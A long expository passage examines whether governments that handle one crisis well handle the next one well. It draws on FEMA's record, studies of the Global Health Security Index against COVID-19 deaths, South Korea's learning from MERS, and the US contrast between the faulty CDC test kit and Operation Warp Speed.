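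Lewis later worked with Mark Richardson and Joshua Clinton on *Elite Perceptions of Agency Ideology and Workforce Skill* (2018), which rates the skill of staff at a range of federal agencies, using a 2014 survey of federal executives. Executives differ in how harshly they rate, and each knows only some agencies, so a statistical model puts the ratings on a common scale. Executives at other agencies have less reason than an agency's own staff to flatter it, but they may be repeating its reputation. Even a skilled workforce can fail if its leaders choose badly or its equipment does not work.

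Ratings from 2014 are a poor guide to the same agencies after 2025. The Trump administration expected the civilian workforce to shrink by about 300,000 employees during 2025, and the cuts hit some agencies much harder than others. The Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal workforce, also cancelled its 2025 employee survey, so researchers lost a yearly comparison of agencies on the same questions when the agencies were changing most.

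### Pockets of effectiveness

Political scientists use the term "pocket of effectiveness" for an agency that performs well inside a government that mostly does not. In *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), the sociologist Erin McDonnell explains how such agencies arise, drawing mainly on unusually effective offices in Ghana's government.

McDonnell starts by observing that even a weak state employs some able and committed people. If they are scattered, each works among colleagues with different habits, and most will eventually give up or leave. If a manager gathers enough of them in one small office, careful work becomes normal there and newcomers learn it from those around them. The manager therefore needs enough control over hiring to choose suitable people and turn away candidates whose only qualification is good connections.

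The effective office still depends on the rest of the government for money, information and permission, so it must also protect itself from failures elsewhere. If another department pays late or loses a file, the office needs some way to carry on, such as a reserve of its own or a friendly official who can speed things up.

This account suggests why agencies in a weak state might differ widely. Suppose a government has 1,000 officials in ten equal offices, and 100 of the officials are outstanding. It could place ten of them in every office, or 55 in one office and five in each of the others. The average is the same, but in the second case one office might perform superbly while the other nine do worse than in the first. Greater competence in one agency would then partly mean less in the others, the opposite of what a general factor would produce. Clustering can't be the whole explanation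 in Ghana and Nigeria, however, where organisations draw new staff from a common pool but manage them very differently.

Rules meant to improve a whole government can make such agencies harder to build. Rich (2023), in *Outsourcing Bureaucracy to Evade Accountability*, argues that rules against corruption can prevent directors from recruiting experts and spending their budgets. Some public servants get around the rules by building capacity outside the official bureaucracy. If Rich is right, personnel records like those from Brazil will understate the capacity of some agencies, because some of their experts are not on the government payroll.

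The right amount of autonomy probably differs between agencies. Stanford CDDRL's *Two Faces of Autonomy* describes work by Katherine Bersch and Francis Fukuyama that distinguishes an agency's independence from its discretion, meaning its freedom to decide how to do its work. They use survey data from Brazilian bureaucrats and caution against adjusting the autonomy of many agencies at once. A health agency that needed the legislature's approval for every step of a vaccination campaign would be too slow, but freedom from such approval might be dangerous in an office that awards building contracts.

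Protection can also fail when a determined president attacks it. Brazil's bureaucracy was known for its strength and autonomy, yet *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance* describes how President Jair Bolsonaro exerted control over the country's environmental agencies. Skilled staff may remain after such a change, but a forecaster can no longer assume that they will be allowed to use their skills.

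### Does an agency's competence last?

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates disaster relief in the United States, failed, succeeded and failed again over thirteen years. When Hurricane Andrew wrecked much of southern Florida in August 1992, federal help took days to arrive, and the emergency director of the worst-hit county publicly asked where the cavalry was. Some members of Congress wanted to abolish the agency.

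In 1993, President Clinton put James Lee Witt in charge of FEMA. Witt had managed emergencies for the state of Arkansas, and was the first head of FEMA to have held such a job. He moved the agency's attention from preparing for nuclear war to natural disasters, and began sending people and supplies towards a disaster before formal requests arrived. FEMA won praise for its work after the Midwestern floods of 1993 and the Los Angeles earthquake of January 1994. Its response to Hurricane Andrew would have been a very poor predictor of its response to the earthquake less than 18 months later.

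FEMA's decline took longer. President George W. Bush first appointed his former campaign manager to run the agency, and then Michael Brown, who had worked for an association of horse breeders. In 2003, FEMA lost its independence when it became part of the new Department of Homeland Security, which focused mainly on terrorism. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005, and thousands of people waited for days in the city's stadium and convention centre without enough food or water. Brown resigned two weeks after the storm.

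FEMA's leadership probably does not explain the whole difference between 1994 and 2005, because Katrina was also a much harder test. The levees broke, most of a large city was under water, and the city and state governments made serious mistakes. FEMA had coped fairly well when four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004, under the same director and department as in 2005, although auditors criticised it for paying people in places that the storms had barely touched. FEMA probably did get worse after Witt left, but it is hard to say by how much because no two disasters are equally difficult.

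Congress tried to make FEMA's next recovery last with a 2006 law that requires the agency's administrator to have experience in emergency management and at least five years of executive leadership. In 2025, President Trump relied on temporary heads, who did not have to meet this requirement, instead of a confirmed administrator. In January he had suggested that he might abolish the agency. In May, the acting head, Cameron Hamilton, told Congress that he did not think abolishing FEMA was in the public interest, and the administration removed him the next day. His successor, David Richardson, had no background in managing natural disasters and left in November. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported that FEMA lost roughly a tenth of its staff in the first half of 2025.

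In July 2025, floods in Texas killed more than 130 people. The *New York Times* reported that FEMA answered nearly all of the roughly 3,000 calls to its disaster assistance line on 5 July, but only about 16% of some 16,000 calls on 7 July. Contracts with the companies that staffed the line had expired on the night of 5 July. Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, had required her personal approval for any spending above $100,000, and the newspaper said she did not renew the contracts until 10 July. Noem called the report false.

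If the newspaper was right, the people who could have answered the calls were still available, and FEMA knew how to run a call centre, having done so two days earlier. To predict the failure, a forecaster would have needed to know about a new rule in FEMA's parent department. A measure of FEMA's own skill taken in June would not have predicted it.

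## Do countries that handle one crisis well handle the next one well?

FEMA's record is hard to interpret because its hurricanes, floods and earthquakes differed so much. Comparison would be easier if many governments faced the same danger at about the same time, and if somebody had rated them beforehand. COVID-19 came close to meeting both conditions.

### The forecast of October 2019

About two months before Chinese officials reported a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, two American organisations ranked 195 countries by their readiness for an epidemic. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the ranking as the *Global Health Security Index* (Cameron, Nuzzo and colleagues, 2019). Analysts answered 140 questions about each country in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, treating the sick, keeping international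 commitments, and the "risk environment", which covers general conditions such as political stability, infrastructure and the effectiveness of the government. Several questions were about whether a country had tested its plans in an exercise or a real outbreak, because untested plans may not work.

The analysts used only published information. They invited all 195 countries to check the data, but only 16 replied. A country could therefore gain points for a plan on a ministry's website and lose them for good practice that nobody had written down.

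The first Global Health Security Index rated no country well prepared for epidemics. The average score was slightly over 40 out of 100, and the 60 richest countries averaged only 51.9, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index Finds No Country Is Prepared for Epidemics* (2019). CIDRAP's *Inaugural Global Health Security Index notes wide readiness gaps* reported that the United States came first, with 83.5, and the United Kingdom second. The lowest US ranking in any category was 19th, for risk environment.

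The Index's makers later said it was an inventory of resources and plans, never meant to predict how countries would respond. But a government that spends money on readiness expects to do better in an epidemic, so it is fair to ask whether countries with high scores did.

### How the forecast fared

In an early study, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found that countries with higher scores on the Index had more COVID-19 deaths per million people, with a correlation of 0.31. Scores on the Joint External Evaluation, the World Health Organization's voluntary review of a country's defences against disease, also correlated with deaths in the wrong direction, at 0.37. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.82 with each other, so two seemingly independent measures of competence can agree closely and both fail to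 predict results. Most of the tests that other researchers published up to 2022 also produced evidence against the Index, according to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*.

Tests of the forecast in the spring of 2020 partly measured when the virus arrived, because it reached rich countries with busy airports early, and these countries tended to have high scores. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the major countries of the European Union and the United Kingdom through the pandemic. Early on, countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per person, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths per person.

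Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* that better-prepared countries also count their dead more completely. A country with few laboratories may report few deaths because it hardly tests anyone. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in a normal period.

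Age matters even more. In Australia, *Global Assessment of COVID-19 Mortality Displacement From 2020 to 2024* reports 31 excess deaths per 100,000 people aged 15 to 64 over those five years, compared with 2,813 per 100,000 aged 85 and over. Rich countries have older populations, so they could respond better than poor countries and still lose a larger share of their people.

Two large studies allowed for these problems and reached different conclusions. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It separately estimated how many people in each country would have caught the virus, and what share of those infected would have died, if every country had average conditions. For infections, these conditions included climate, altitude, population density and income. For deaths among the infected, they included age, body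 weight, smoking, air pollution and income.

They then compared the adjusted outcomes with 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society. Neither the Index nor any of its six categories predicted either outcome. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all had low scores but also low estimated rates of infection and death. The conditions they had adjusted for left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained.

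The more favourable study, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), compared 183 countries up to the end of 2021. It divided each country's actual excess deaths by the number it would have had if each age group had died at the American rate. A ratio of 2 means the country had twice as many deaths as expected at American rates, given its age structure.

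Before this adjustment, the Index had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths, at 0.11. Afterwards the correlation was −0.39, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths. If the scores were normally distributed, a country above the median on the Index would have had about a 63% chance of a below-median death ratio. Among countries with equal income, those scoring five points higher had a death ratio about 0.21 lower.

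### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies took their data on deaths from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), so the data source can't explain why they disagree. The edition of the Index can't explain it either, because Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the 2021 edition but got nearly identical results with the 2019 one.

One likely reason is that Bollyky and colleagues analyzed infections and deaths among infected people separately. If a prepared country had 10% fewer infections, and 10% fewer of its infected people died, it would have 19% fewer deaths. Each 10% difference might be too small to detect even if the 19% difference was large enough. They also adjusted for more conditions, including some, such as smoking and air pollution, that partly depend on how well a country has been governed. Adjusting for these may remove some of the benefit of good government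 from the results.

However, the favourable result depends on using IHME's estimates of excess deaths. When Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist* instead, the relationship disappeared. In countries scoring below 40 on the Index, IHME's estimates were generally two to three times as high as the World Health Organization's. Most countries in sub-Saharan Africa and much of Asia don't register deaths completely, so all three organisations estimate excess deaths there with statistical models. If a model predicts many deaths where health care is poor, its estimates will correlate with preparedness whether or not preparedness reduced deaths.

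Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two organisations relied too heavily on official counts, and cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the government had reported. They may be right, but three of the eight authors worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the Index, and a fourth had helped lead its first edition. To their credit, they published the unfavourable check themselves. Goldschmidt's result for Europe, where death records are good, offers some independent support, but it covers few countries.

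In the study by Ledesma and colleagues, government effectiveness, one small part of the Index, correlated with a country's death ratio at −0.60. None of the categories that deal specifically with disease correlated more strongly than −0.34. Adjusting for income hardly changed the estimated effect of government effectiveness. Its category, risk environment, was also the only one that still predicted fewer deaths with the other two sets of estimates. A general measure of government thus predicted COVID-19 deaths better than specialised measures of readiness for epidemics, and about as well as a typical indicator correlates with Hanson and Sigman's index of state capacity.

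This supports a general factor, but less firmly than a correlation of −0.60 suggests. Bollyky and colleagues found no significant association between government effectiveness and either of their outcomes. They had adjusted both outcomes for income, which could have hidden an association because income is closely correlated with government effectiveness. But Ledesma and colleagues still found an association after a similar adjustment. The evidence leans towards some competence carrying over from ordinary government to the pandemic, but nobody has resolved the conflict between the studies.

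Neither study supports the Index's forecast for its top-ranked country, the United States. It came 41st in age-adjusted excess deaths among the 57 high-income countries that Ledesma and colleagues examined. In 2020, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* explained that the Index gave the country credit for strong laboratories and disease surveillance but didn't consider how individual states tested people and reported the results. The Index also rewarded countries that had not restricted trade and travel during outbreaks, in line with the international health rules of the time. This indicator's correlation with death ratios was only 0.04, and several of the most successful governments in 2020 closed their borders.

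### Trust

In the study by Bollyky and colleagues, the measures that did predict infections were mostly about trust. Countries where more people trusted the government had fewer infections, as did countries where more people said most others could be trusted. Trust in government accounted for about 7% of the variation in infections, and trust between people for about 17%. Countries with less corruption also had fewer infections.

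Denmark ranks higher than about three-quarters of countries on both trust in government and trust between people. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that the world would have had 13% fewer infections if every country had at least Denmark's level of trust in government. If every country had at least Denmark's level of trust between people, they estimate 40% fewer infections, with a wide margin of error from 24% to 51%. Both estimates assume that trust itself prevented infections.

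Trust plausibly reduces infections because a government can order people to stay at home but can't watch every household, so much depends on whether people comply and expect their neighbours to comply. Trust did not predict the share of infected people who died, which fits this explanation, since an infected person's survival depends mainly on age, health and treatment. Among middle- and high-income countries, those with more trust and less corruption had also vaccinated more people by September 2021.

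It is still uncertain whether trust in government itself improved pandemic outcomes. Polls covered only some countries, and people in authoritarian states may tell a pollster that they trust the government when they don't. Trust is also lower where inequality and corruption are high, and either could have worsened the pandemic in other ways. Ledesma and colleagues found that countries with more public confidence in the government had fewer deaths, but they found no clear link between deaths and trust in the government's medical advice.

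Even if trust does cause better results, it doesn't necessarily reflect a government's competence. A government may have earned trust through decades of good administration, so that its earlier competence helps in a new crisis. But trust between neighbours may have little to do with the government. Trust also matters much more for tasks that need millions of people to cooperate, such as isolating the sick, than for signing a contract with a vaccine manufacturer.

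### Containing the virus and vaccinating against it

The COVID-19 pandemic required governments to do two very different jobs. In 2020 they had to contain the virus without a vaccine, and in 2021 they had to obtain vaccines and give them to as many people as possible. If competence at handling a pandemic were a single capacity, most governments that contained the virus well should also have vaccinated quickly.

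| Country | Reported COVID-19 deaths per million in 2020 | Half the population fully vaccinated | Excess deaths per 100,000, 2020–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Below 1 | Late November 2021 | 50–150 |
| New Zealand | 5 | Mid-October 2021 | Below 0 |
| Singapore | 5 | Late July 2021 | 50–150 |
| South Korea | About 20 | Start of October 2021 | 50–150 |
| Japan | About 30 | Mid-September 2021 | 50–150 |
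| Australia | 35 | October 2021 | 66 |
| Israel | 360 | March 2021 | 50–150 |
| United States | About 1,050 | Early August 2021 | Over 250 |
| United Kingdom | About 1,100 | Early July 2021 | Over 250 |

The totals for Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom come from *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* and run to December 2022. In New Zealand, fewer people died in those three years than earlier trends suggested, according to *Covid-19 related excess mortality*. For the other five countries, national death counts give only a rough range, because the estimate depends on how many deaths are expected in a normal year.

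The countries in this group that contained the virus early were generally slower to vaccinate. Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States had the most deaths in 2020, and all three vaccinated half their people before Japan, South Korea, Australia, New Zealand or Taiwan did. Rankings of the nine countries by how few deaths they had in 2020 and by how early they vaccinated correlate at about −0.7. Singapore is the exception, with very few deaths and a fast vaccination campaign.

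Data from nine rich countries can't establish whether the two abilities are related worldwide. Most poor countries couldn't buy enough vaccine in 2021, however well they had contained the virus. Comparing only similar countries also weakens correlations (range restriction), but that would push a positive correlation towards zero and wouldn't by itself produce a strongly negative one.

The most likely explanation is that governments with few deaths felt less urgency. South Korea's prime minister, Chung Sye-kyun, admitted in December 2020 that officials had not thought they would need to rely much on vaccines, because the country had only about 100 new cases a day when its vaccine task force began work. Australia's prime minister said in March 2021 that vaccination was not a race. Israel, which had lost far more people, paid a high price for early deliveries and agreed to share health data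 with Pfizer. So the order of the countries in 2021 reflects how much governments wanted vaccines early and what they offered for them, as well as how capable they were.

The slow starters also caught up. By the end of 2021, more than 80% of South Koreans had received two doses, compared with a little over 60% of Americans. Buying vaccine early and persuading people to take it were partly separate tasks, and the United States did much better at buying.

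A slow start did little harm in a country that had kept the virus out. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action* estimates that Australia had 3.9 excess deaths per 100,000 people by December 2020 and 8.7 by December 2021, compared with 158 and 254 in Belgium. Over the next year, after the Omicron variant had spread and Australia had opened its borders, Australia added 57 and Belgium 55. Australia's advantage came entirely from the first two years, before almost everyone was exposed to the virus.

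Cumulative death totals make lasting success look more common than it was. Countries with high death rates in 2020, such as Belgium, the United Kingdom and the United States, still had high totals in 2022, but those totals include deaths from 2020. Good results were also hard to repeat. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries* reports that 20 countries and territories had fewer deaths than expected in 2020, but only New Zealand and Barbados did in 2021.

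Preventing infections and treating the infected may also require different abilities. Bollyky and colleagues found that Taiwan and Vietnam had few infections, but an unusually large share of those infected died. Georgia and Qatar showed the opposite pattern.

### Learning from the last outbreak

South Korea handled MERS badly in 2015 but handled COVID-19 much better in 2020. MERS is caused by a more lethal coronavirus than the one that causes COVID-19. In May 2015, a man came home from the Middle East with MERS and visited several clinics and hospitals before doctors diagnosed it. The government refused for more than two weeks to name the hospitals where people were catching the virus, so patients and visitors kept going to them. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38.

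The government changed its rules afterwards to let regulators approve new tests quickly in an emergency. The new rules also let health officials use phone and card records to trace infected people's movements, and required them to tell the public where infections had occurred. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four known COVID-19 cases, officials met test manufacturers at Seoul's main railway station and promised fast approval. Regulators approved the first commercial test about a week later. By the end of February, laboratories were running more than 10,000 tests a day.

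MERS probably explains much of South Korea's improvement, because officials used powers that had not existed in 2015. The country had also changed presidents since 2015, and it's hard to say how much that contributed. Taiwan created a central command for epidemics after SARS killed dozens of people there in 2003. Its officials began boarding flights from Wuhan to check passengers on 31 December 2019.

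Experience with these diseases might therefore explain good responses in 2020 better than general capacity does. Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan had both, so we can't use them to tell which explanation is better. For that, we need countries that had only one.

Vietnam had dealt with SARS but was much poorer than most of the countries in the table, and it reported only 35 COVID-19 deaths in 2020 among almost 100 million people. New Zealand and Iceland, which are well governed but had hardly any experience with SARS or MERS, also did well. Belgium also had little experience and ranks near the top of Hanson and Sigman's index, but it had one of the highest death rates in Europe in 2020. Canada is well governed and had experience with SARS, which killed 44 people there in 2003 and led the government to set up a national public health agency. It still reported about 400 COVID-19 deaths per million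 in 2020, many of them in care homes.

Among rich states, experience was a better predictor of first-year performance than general capacity, though it was neither necessary nor sufficient for doing well. There are few cases, and other explanations are possible. Most of the places with recent experience are in East Asia, where many people already wore masks when they were ill. New Zealand, Iceland and Taiwan are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed, so all four could control who came in.

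Governments also seem to have learned narrow lessons. Tracing, isolation and hospital hygiene ended the outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS in 2015 without a vaccine. Officials could learn a great deal from those outbreaks about containing a virus, but very little about ordering vaccines that did not yet exist. This fits with Taiwan and South Korea vaccinating late. Vietnam had also vaccinated few people when the Delta variant broke through its controls in 2021, and more than 30,000 people died there that year.

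Experience doesn't guarantee that officials will do the same task better next time. After hiding the early spread of SARS, China built a national system for reporting infectious diseases. But local officials still had reasons to keep bad news quiet, and in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease.

### Earthquakes, reactors and crowds

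Evidence from other kinds of disaster supports a general effect of good government, at least across countries with very different levels of wealth. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied yearly disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries did not have fewer disasters than poorer ones, but they had fewer deaths. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

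In January 2010, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in Haiti killed well over 100,000 people. In February, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile released about 500 times as much energy but killed only about 525. Haiti was unlucky that its earthquake struck close to the capital, but Chile had also enforced strict building rules for decades. Chile's tsunami warning system did much worse than its buildings. The navy cancelled the warning too early, and waves then killed more than 150 people.

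Kahn's study relates disaster deaths to the general quality of institutions, so it doesn't show whether countries that protect people from one kind of disaster also protect them from another. A direct test would score the same large group of governments on several different kinds of crisis, such as an epidemic, an earthquake and a banking panic, and correlate the scores. Hardly any research does this. One obstacle is that many countries never face a major earthquake or a reactor accident, so they can't be scored on how they handle one.

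Ledesma and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between government effectiveness and low COVID-19 deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that government effectiveness also correlates at 0.50 with low deaths in natural disasters. If nothing else linked the two outcomes, they would correlate with each other at 0.30. A country above the median at handling natural disasters would then have about a 60% chance of being above the median at handling the pandemic, only a little better than the 50% expected by chance. The true correlation could be higher, because a shared cause such as wealth may affect both outcomes in ways the effectiveness rating doesn't capture.

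Performance can vary widely even within a single disaster, as it did in Japan. The government tightened its building rules in 1981. When a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the north-east coast on 11 March 2011, most modern buildings stood, and the high-speed trains stopped without any passenger deaths. But the tsunami drowned the great majority of the roughly 18,000 people who died or disappeared.

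The tsunami also flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station and knocked out the generators that powered its cooling systems, and three reactors melted down. The station's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had prepared for waves of about 6 metres. In 2008, its engineers calculated that a wave could reach more than 15 metres, but the company put off building better defences. The nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and did not force the company to act. In 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident "a profoundly manmade disaster".

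The quality of Japan's buildings was a poor guide to the quality of its nuclear regulation, although both involved engineering for the same natural hazard. Regulation also doesn't fully explain the failure at Fukushima Daiichi. The Onagawa nuclear power station was closer to the earthquake's epicentre and had the same regulator, but a different company had built it on higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely.

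South Korea provides a similar contrast within a few years. On the night of 29 October 2022, well over 100,000 people celebrated Halloween in Itaewon, a nightlife district of Seoul. A crush in a narrow, sloping alley killed 159 people, counting a survivor who took his own life weeks later. The police received the first call warning that people might be crushed almost four hours beforehand, and ten more calls followed before the disaster. The police had assigned 137 officers to the area, many of them to look for crime and drugs. The event had no official organiser, so nobody had a clear legal duty to write a safety plan.

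Controlling a crowd was surely easier than containing COVID-19, and South Korea's police regularly managed large protests. But neither the district office nor the local police had treated Halloween as an event that needed crowd control. The health officials who had learned from MERS had no part in these decisions.

After the *Sewol* ferry sank in 2014 and killed 304 people, South Korea's government built a national radio network so that police, firefighters and other services could talk to one another in an emergency. The network was working on the night of the Itaewon crush, but the agencies barely used it to coordinate.

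## Why did the United States deliver COVID-19 vaccines quickly and tests late?

South Korea's health officials and police worked for different agencies and had learned from different disasters, so it is not very surprising that one succeeded and the other failed. The American contrast in 2020 needs more explanation because one department, Health and Human Services (HHS), was responsible for both the late tests and the early vaccines.

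### The faulty test kit

On 7 January 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the HHS agency that fights infectious diseases, asked the lead scientist of one of its research laboratories to plan a test for the new virus. China published the virus's genome three days later. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023) reports that the laboratory had two or three scientists, an annual budget of $200,000 to $300,000 and no written procedures for making test kits. On 15 January, the lead scientist asked for about 20 more people with experience in fields such as manufacturing and quality control. About 13 came, some of them part-time, and CDC staff remembered the scientist pleading with colleagues elsewhere in the agency for help.

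Each kit held three sets of short DNA strands, called N1, N2 and N3, which attach to different parts of the virus's genome. The laboratory had no samples from patients, so it also needed artificial viral material to check that the kits worked. Outside manufacturers said they could not start for at least two weeks, so the laboratory pressed a second CDC laboratory, which was already making the strands, to make the viral material too. The second laboratory normally kept these jobs apart, because a trace of viral material in a kit can make an uninfected sample test positive. It agreed, and tried to reduce the risk by using separate machines in separate rooms.

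The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the HHS agency that regulates medicines and medical tests, authorised the kit on 4 February, a day after receiving the complete application. The CDC began shipping it two days later, before finishing its quality checks. Its staff were using about four versions of the checking procedure because they kept their documents in incompatible computer systems. By 12 February, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022), 26 public health laboratories had reported problems with N3. Six had problems with N1.

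The CDC concluded in December 2021 that contamination during manufacturing had caused false positives and that a design flaw might have contributed. Dark Daily (2024) reports that an independent workgroup found contamination in N1 and poor design in N3.

The other two sets were enough to detect the new virus without N3, which the CDC had added to recognise related viruses in case this one mutated. But the FDA did not let laboratories leave N3 out until 26 February, after the CDC had supplied data showing that this would not make the results worse. Laboratories that had trouble only with N3 therefore could not use the test for 16 days after the first complaints, even though their other two sets worked.

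### Why no other test was ready

The faulty kit would have mattered much less if hospitals and universities had been using their own tests. Outside emergencies, the FDA generally let qualified laboratories develop and use such tests without its approval. But on 4 February the health secretary declared that the outbreak justified emergency authorisations. The FDA then expected any laboratory with its own test for the virus to get an authorisation, which made it harder to start testing. The Government Accountability Office's *COVID-19* (2022) states that no other test was available outside the CDC until 29 February.

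The FDA was slow to notice the shortage because it dealt with the CDC, which had developed the test, rather than with the laboratories using it. It assumed that dozens of laboratories were testing. On 21 February, the CDC told the FDA that only seven public health laboratories were using the kit, but that they and the CDC's own laboratories were meeting the country's needs. Three days later, the laboratories' association asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. On 28 February, the CDC started sending out corrected kits. The next day, the FDA announced that qualified laboratories could begin testing at once and apply for authorisation within 15 working days.

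In its defence, the FDA points out that no developer except the CDC sent it data from clinical samples until the end of February. But samples were scarce, and many laboratories didn't know they could apply. Of 226 developers that had tried to get material for checking their tests, 173 told the HHS Office of Inspector General that getting it was at least somewhat challenging. MedTech Dive reported that two groups GAO consulted thought the authorisation process may have "stymied" the early response. Companies also had commercial reasons to hesitate. Robert Redfield, then the CDC's director, said in an interview quoted by Good Morning America that firms had rushed to develop tests in earlier outbreaks, only to find "there was no market for the test" by the time they finished.

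Seven laboratories told the FDA within a week of the rule change that they would start testing, and 65 had done so by late March. The old rule had evidently held some laboratories back, though perhaps not many in February. It also had a purpose, since the FDA later found problems of design or validation in 82 of 125 applications for tests that laboratories had developed themselves. One of the first seven laboratories withdrew its test because of contamination similar to that in the CDC's test.

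The first corrected kits came 22 days after the first faulty ones. The CDC still produced a working test within two months of seeing the genome, which it said was faster than for earlier diseases. The delay did so much harm because the whole country depended on one kit while the virus was spreading. If infections doubled every four days, they would multiply about 45 times in 22 days. According to Medical Xpress (2023), the independent workgroup concluded that health agencies were slow to recommend protective measures because they did not know how far the virus had spread.

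Contractors soon produced the CDC's test by the million, so the kit doesn't explain the later shortage of testing. Laboratories had run short of swabs and chemicals. Danielle Allen and Glen Weyl led a research group that advised the White House that spring. They recall in *Failing the COVID Test* (2022) that the country was running about 100,000 tests a day when they and CDC analysts estimated that suppressing the virus would take about 5 million a day.

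### How Operation Warp Speed worked

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. HHS ran it jointly with the Defense Department. Moncef Slaoui, who had led vaccine development at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, was its chief scientific adviser. General Gustave Perna, who had commanded the Army's supply organisation, ran operations. The goal was to supply 300 million doses of a safe and effective vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. The budget grew from about $10 billion to roughly $18 billion by the autumn.

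New vaccines usually take years, partly because companies limit their financial risk. A company waits for the results of one trial before paying for the next, and avoids building a large factory for a vaccine that may fail. Operation Warp Speed moved much of this risk to taxpayers. In the essay *Incapacitated* (2022), Brink Lindsey of the Niskanen Center, a policy institute in Washington, explains that the government paid for trials and factories, promised to buy large quantities of any successful vaccine, and let companies run different trial phases at the same time. Factories made doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and the government would have had to throw them away if the trials had failed.

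Companies still had to complete large trials. Moderna and Pfizer both began theirs on 27 July, with about 30,000 and 44,000 volunteers respectively.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) notes that officials chose six vaccine candidates, two from each of three types that stimulate immunity in different ways. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a piece of the virus. Viral vector vaccines deliver the instructions inside a harmless virus, and protein vaccines contain the piece itself.

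| Developer | Type of vaccine | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | 18 December 2020 |
| Johnson & Johnson | Viral vector | 27 February 2021 |
| Novavax | Protein | 13 July 2022 |
| AstraZeneca and Oxford University | Viral vector | None |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | None |

Only two of the six vaccine candidates were authorised in 2020. If officials had picked one at random, they would have had a one in three chance of an authorised vaccine that year. Picking two at random would have raised the chance to 60%. For testing, by contrast, the CDC had relied on a single kit in January.

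The Defense Department contributed contracting officers and logistics. It used a type of agreement exempt from many federal purchasing rules, so officials could settle terms with companies in weeks. The government also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to give vaccine makers priority for scarce materials. Military staff filled in when factories lacked quality-control workers, according to Citeline's *How Operation Warp Speed Helps Clear Obstacles To COVID-19 Vaccine Production*. The CDC's laboratory had needed similar help in January but got only part of it.

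### What the programme did not do

Much of the scientific work was complete before the programme began. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman at the University of Pennsylvania found a way to alter mRNA so that it provoked less inflammation. By 2017, scientists at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the HHS agency that funds and carries out medical research, and their university colleagues had shown how to hold the spike protein of MERS in the shape that best trains the immune system. NIH and Moderna used both advances to design a vaccine within days of seeing the new virus's genome. The first volunteer received it on 16 March, two months before Operation Warp Speed existed, and in April another HHS office promised Moderna up to $483 million.

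The programme gave Moderna more money for the trials, help with manufacturing and an order in August for 100 million doses, worth about $1.5 billion. Moderna had never brought a product to market, so it probably could not have built up production so fast on its own.

Pfizer, by contrast, paid for its own trials and factories, and its partner BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government. Lindsey writes that Pfizer took no funds from Operation Warp Speed, which is right about development but omits a July contract in which the programme agreed to pay $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine. Pfizer therefore knew it would have a large buyer, though it would probably have expected one anyway. In December, the US government also agreed to help it obtain scarce materials.

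Since Pfizer finished a week before Moderna, the United States might well have had its first vaccine at about the same time without Operation Warp Speed. But it would have had far fewer doses in early 2021, and no backup if Pfizer's trial had failed.

### Slow vaccinations and better tests

The programme delivered vaccines by its target date, but far fewer doses than originally planned. By the end of January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released about 64 million doses, compared with the original target of 300 million. By the end of March, the government had received nearly 200 million, roughly what the two companies' contracts required.

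The first weeks of vaccination went worse. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of December. Manufacturers and distributors had delivered more than 12 million doses by then, but only about 2.8 million people had received one. The federal plan left giving the shots mostly to states, hospitals and pharmacies, and Congress did not approve the main funding for this until late December. Perna apologised publicly for telling states to expect more doses than they got. GAO later collected complaints about the early rollout and noted some federal steps to improve it. By mid-April, Americans were receiving more than 3 million doses a day.

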